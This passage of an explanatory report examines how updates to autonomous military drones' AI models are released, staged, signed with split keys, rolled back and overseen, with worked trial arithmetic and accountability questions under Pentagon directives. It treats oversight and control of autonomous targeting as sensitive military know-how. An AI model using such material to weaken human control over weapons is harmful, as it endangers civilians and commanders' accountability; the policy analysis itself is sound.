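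A single office can see results from the whole fleet, keep one record of versions and bring the best testers together. It can also become a bottleneck. If it can test five updates a day and heavy fighting produces eight, the backlog grows by three a day. After a month, 90 updates are waiting, which would take the office 18 days to test.

Theatre commanders, who each run the war in one region, know the local terrain and suffer directly from delay. But letting them release updates doesn't by itself reduce the harm from bad ones. Suppose ten theatre offices each send one update a week to their own tenth of the fleet, and 2 per cent of updates are bad. Together they would release about ten bad updates a year, each reaching a tenth of the drones. A central office sending one update a week to the whole fleet would release about one bad update a year, which would reach every drone. The average harm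 is the same, though delegation spreads it out. If the theatre offices have fewer testers and let through twice as many faults, the harm doubles.

Under automatic release, a computer sends out any update that passes fixed tests and stays within limits that people have set. This takes minutes, but a faulty update can go out if the tests miss the fault, as happened when a faulty CrowdStrike file passed an automated check.

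A force can combine the three methods and choose according to what each update contains. The table gives one cautious way to do this.

| Payload | Who could release it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a known dummy | Computer, automatically | Can only prevent an attack; expires after a day |
| Radar signature or jammed frequency | Theatre commander | Central experts check it within a day |
| Confidence needed to report a target | Theatre commander | May raise it, but not lower it |
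| New weights, where a person approves each target | Theatre commander | Fixed test pictures, then staged release |
| New weights, where the drone selects targets | Central office | The same, plus legal review |
| New code | Central office | Full tests and two signatures |

The table gives commanders more freedom to make drones cautious than to make them aggressive, but caution also has risks. An enemy could protect real tanks by planting false reports that they are dummies, so entries that list dummies should expire. A higher confidence threshold also makes drones miss more targets.

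### Who answers for a bad update

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever office released the software. Individual responsibility is harder to settle. A commander is generally liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. But a commander who receives new model weights can't tell by inspecting them that the software will misclassify lorries as missile launchers.

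The Department of Defense requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. It also makes the service that owns a weapon responsible for noticing when a change requires more tests. The directive doesn't specify who is accountable for a faulty update. The June memorandum holds commanders and heads of agencies accountable, but for duties concerning free speech, surveillance and privacy.

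It seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could have checked. The officer who releases an update would answer for whether the tests were good enough, and the commander would answer for using the drones only in conditions the tests covered. If an update tested over farmland fails in a city, the fault is mainly the commander's, provided somebody told him about the limit. If updates are released automatically, the person who set the limits would answer for them.

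A Pentagon instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, holds developers fully accountable for code they produce with AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security.

### Signatures, split keys and a way back

A digital signature lets a drone check where an update came from. The releasing office runs the file through a function that reduces it to a short string, called a digest, and signs the digest with a secret key. Each drone carries a matching public key that can only check signatures, so an enemy who captures a drone can't use its key to sign updates. If an intruder alters even one weight, the digest changes and the drone rejects the file. But a valid signature doesn't show that the model works well, and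 an intruder who steals the secret key can sign altered files that the drones will accept.

Splitting the authority between offices reduces that risk. Suppose a laboratory, a test centre and a headquarters each hold a key, and each has a 5 per cent chance of losing it to an intruder in a given year. If drones accept updates signed by any two of the three, the chance that an intruder can forge an update falls from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The force can also still release updates when one office is out of contact. If each office is reachable 95 per cent of the time, at least two are reachable 99.3 per cent of the time. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk of forgery to about 0.01 per cent, but the force could release updates only 86 per cent of the time.

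These figures hold only if the offices fail independently. If all three store their keys on the same kind of server, one flaw could expose all the keys. Splitting keys also does not protect against a bad update that every office approves in good faith.

Version records link each drone to the weights it was using, the pictures used to train them, the test results and the people who approved them. If a drone hits a civilian lorry, investigators can find and ground every other drone with the same version. The Pentagon's software instruction requires a related record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software.

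Rollback returns a drone to an earlier version of its software. The drone keeps the old version in a second part of its memory and starts it if the new one fails to start properly. This would have spared CrowdStrike's customers many manual repairs, but it helps less when software crashes in flight. An enemy may also try to force drones back to a version whose weaknesses it knows, so a drone should accept a rollback order only if the order carries a fresh signature. Rollback also restores old faults, so a fleet that had learned to ignore inflatable tanks would start attacking them again.

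### A day's trial on 50 drones

Staged release delays an update, and a simple calculation can show when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose the update that lets drones recognise the dummy has a flaw that destroys the drone on 2 per cent of sorties. The fleet has 1,000 drones, and each flies twice a day. If all of them receive the update at once, the flaw destroys about 40 drones on the first day, after which the force withdraws the update.

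In a one-day trial, 50 drones fly 100 sorties. The chance that the flaw appears in none of them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, so the trial catches it 87 per cent of the time. A trial with ten drones, which fly 20 sorties, catches it 33 per cent of the time. The last column includes losses during the trial and, if the trial misses the flaw, the 40 losses on the first day of full release.

| Drones in the trial | Chance of catching the flaw | Average number of drones lost to it |
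|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 |
| 10 | 33% | 27 |
| 50 | 87% | 7 |
| 90 | 97% | 5 |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 8 |

Beyond about 90 drones, a larger trial loses more drones than it saves.

The trial also delays the fix by a day for the rest of the fleet. In the earlier example, a drone meets the dummy once in every 500 sorties, so about four of the 950 drones outside the trial are wasted on dummies that day. The trial saves 33 drones, but only if the update contains the flaw. It is therefore worthwhile if more than about 12 per cent of updates have a flaw like this one. For the ten-drone trial, the figure is about 31 per cent, because it causes the same delay but saves far fewer drones.

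If a more urgent threat, such as a new jammer, were bringing down one sortie in ten and the update defeated it, the force would lose 190 drones by waiting a day, far more than the trial could save. It should then release the update at once and be ready to roll it back, or shorten the trial, since a hundred drones can fly 100 sorties in half a day.

The 87 per cent figure assumes that somebody recognises the flaw whenever it appears. If people mistakenly blame jamming for half the losses it causes, the chance of detecting the flaw in the trial falls to 63 per cent. The trial drones should also come from several sectors, since flying 50 drones over the same forest won't reveal a flaw that appears only over snow.

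### Overseeing central and distributed swarms

Under central control, a commander can examine a single plan before launch, change part of it and follow every drone's reports in one place, but only while the communication links work. A distributed swarm may have no complete plan to examine, so the commander has to set limits beforehand, such as an area, a time and the kinds of target the drones may attack.

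Directive 3000.09 requires limits of this kind. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or ask the operator. A drone that has lost its link can't ask, so it must break off. It also can't receive a recall order. One remedy is permission to attack that expires after, say, 15 minutes unless the commander renews it, but then an enemy can stop an attack by jamming the renewal.

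Just Security describes a case in which limits set beforehand may not be enough. A brigade sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, or how far the commander would be responsible if the resulting attacks broke the law. After 20 minutes at 20 km/h, a tank could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. With a working link, the commander can review the new situation and choose again. Without one, the drones follow their software's definition of "the same formation", a definition the commander may never have seen.

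Central control doesn't by itself reduce the commander's workload. If each of 50 drones finds a possible target every ten minutes, somebody has to make a decision every 12 seconds. The US armed forces may respond by asking people to monitor instead of approve. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes revised targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

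Updates make oversight harder under both centralised and distributed control, because operators expect the drones to behave as they did before the update. The directive requires testers to look for unplanned behaviour, which they can't find in a distributed swarm by testing one drone, because the drones may affect each other. Five drones form 10 pairs, and 50 drones form 1,225.

A commander oversees a centrally controlled swarm mainly during the mission, but oversees a distributed swarm mainly before it. The commander of a distributed swarm should therefore at least know what each software update changed.

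### Too slow for war, too fast for the testers

Many people in the armed forces think approvals take too long, and the Pentagon's leaders agree. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of counter-drone equipment. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it will not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

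ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the new rules, which require officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and to use test results from other services. Where tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials must issue interim or time-limited approvals. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. A 10-day review is quick for a new weapon, but if the enemy changes its decoys every 30 days, it uses up a third of the time in which an update is useful.

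According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo also bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If the software changes every week, someone must still decide which changes are material.

Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of autonomous weapons, called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to their ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Frequent updates also make tests less reliable. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a model on the same 100 pictures and release the one that scores best. If every version really recognises 90 per cent of targets and their errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 95 per cent, by luck. Engineers therefore need new pictures for the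 final check, and pictures of the latest decoys are the hardest to get.

Both complaints can be right, because they concern different parts of the delay. A force can shorten the wait for a signature without making the drones less safe, since that wait produces no evidence about the update. A day of test flights does produce evidence and is often worth the delay. The directive's senior review probably caused little of the delay, at least up to 2019, because no weapon had needed one by then, though the prospect of review may have discouraged some projects.

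The Senate's proposed command would do its own operational testing. This would probably shorten the queue for testing, but the testers would work for the commander who is waiting for the update.
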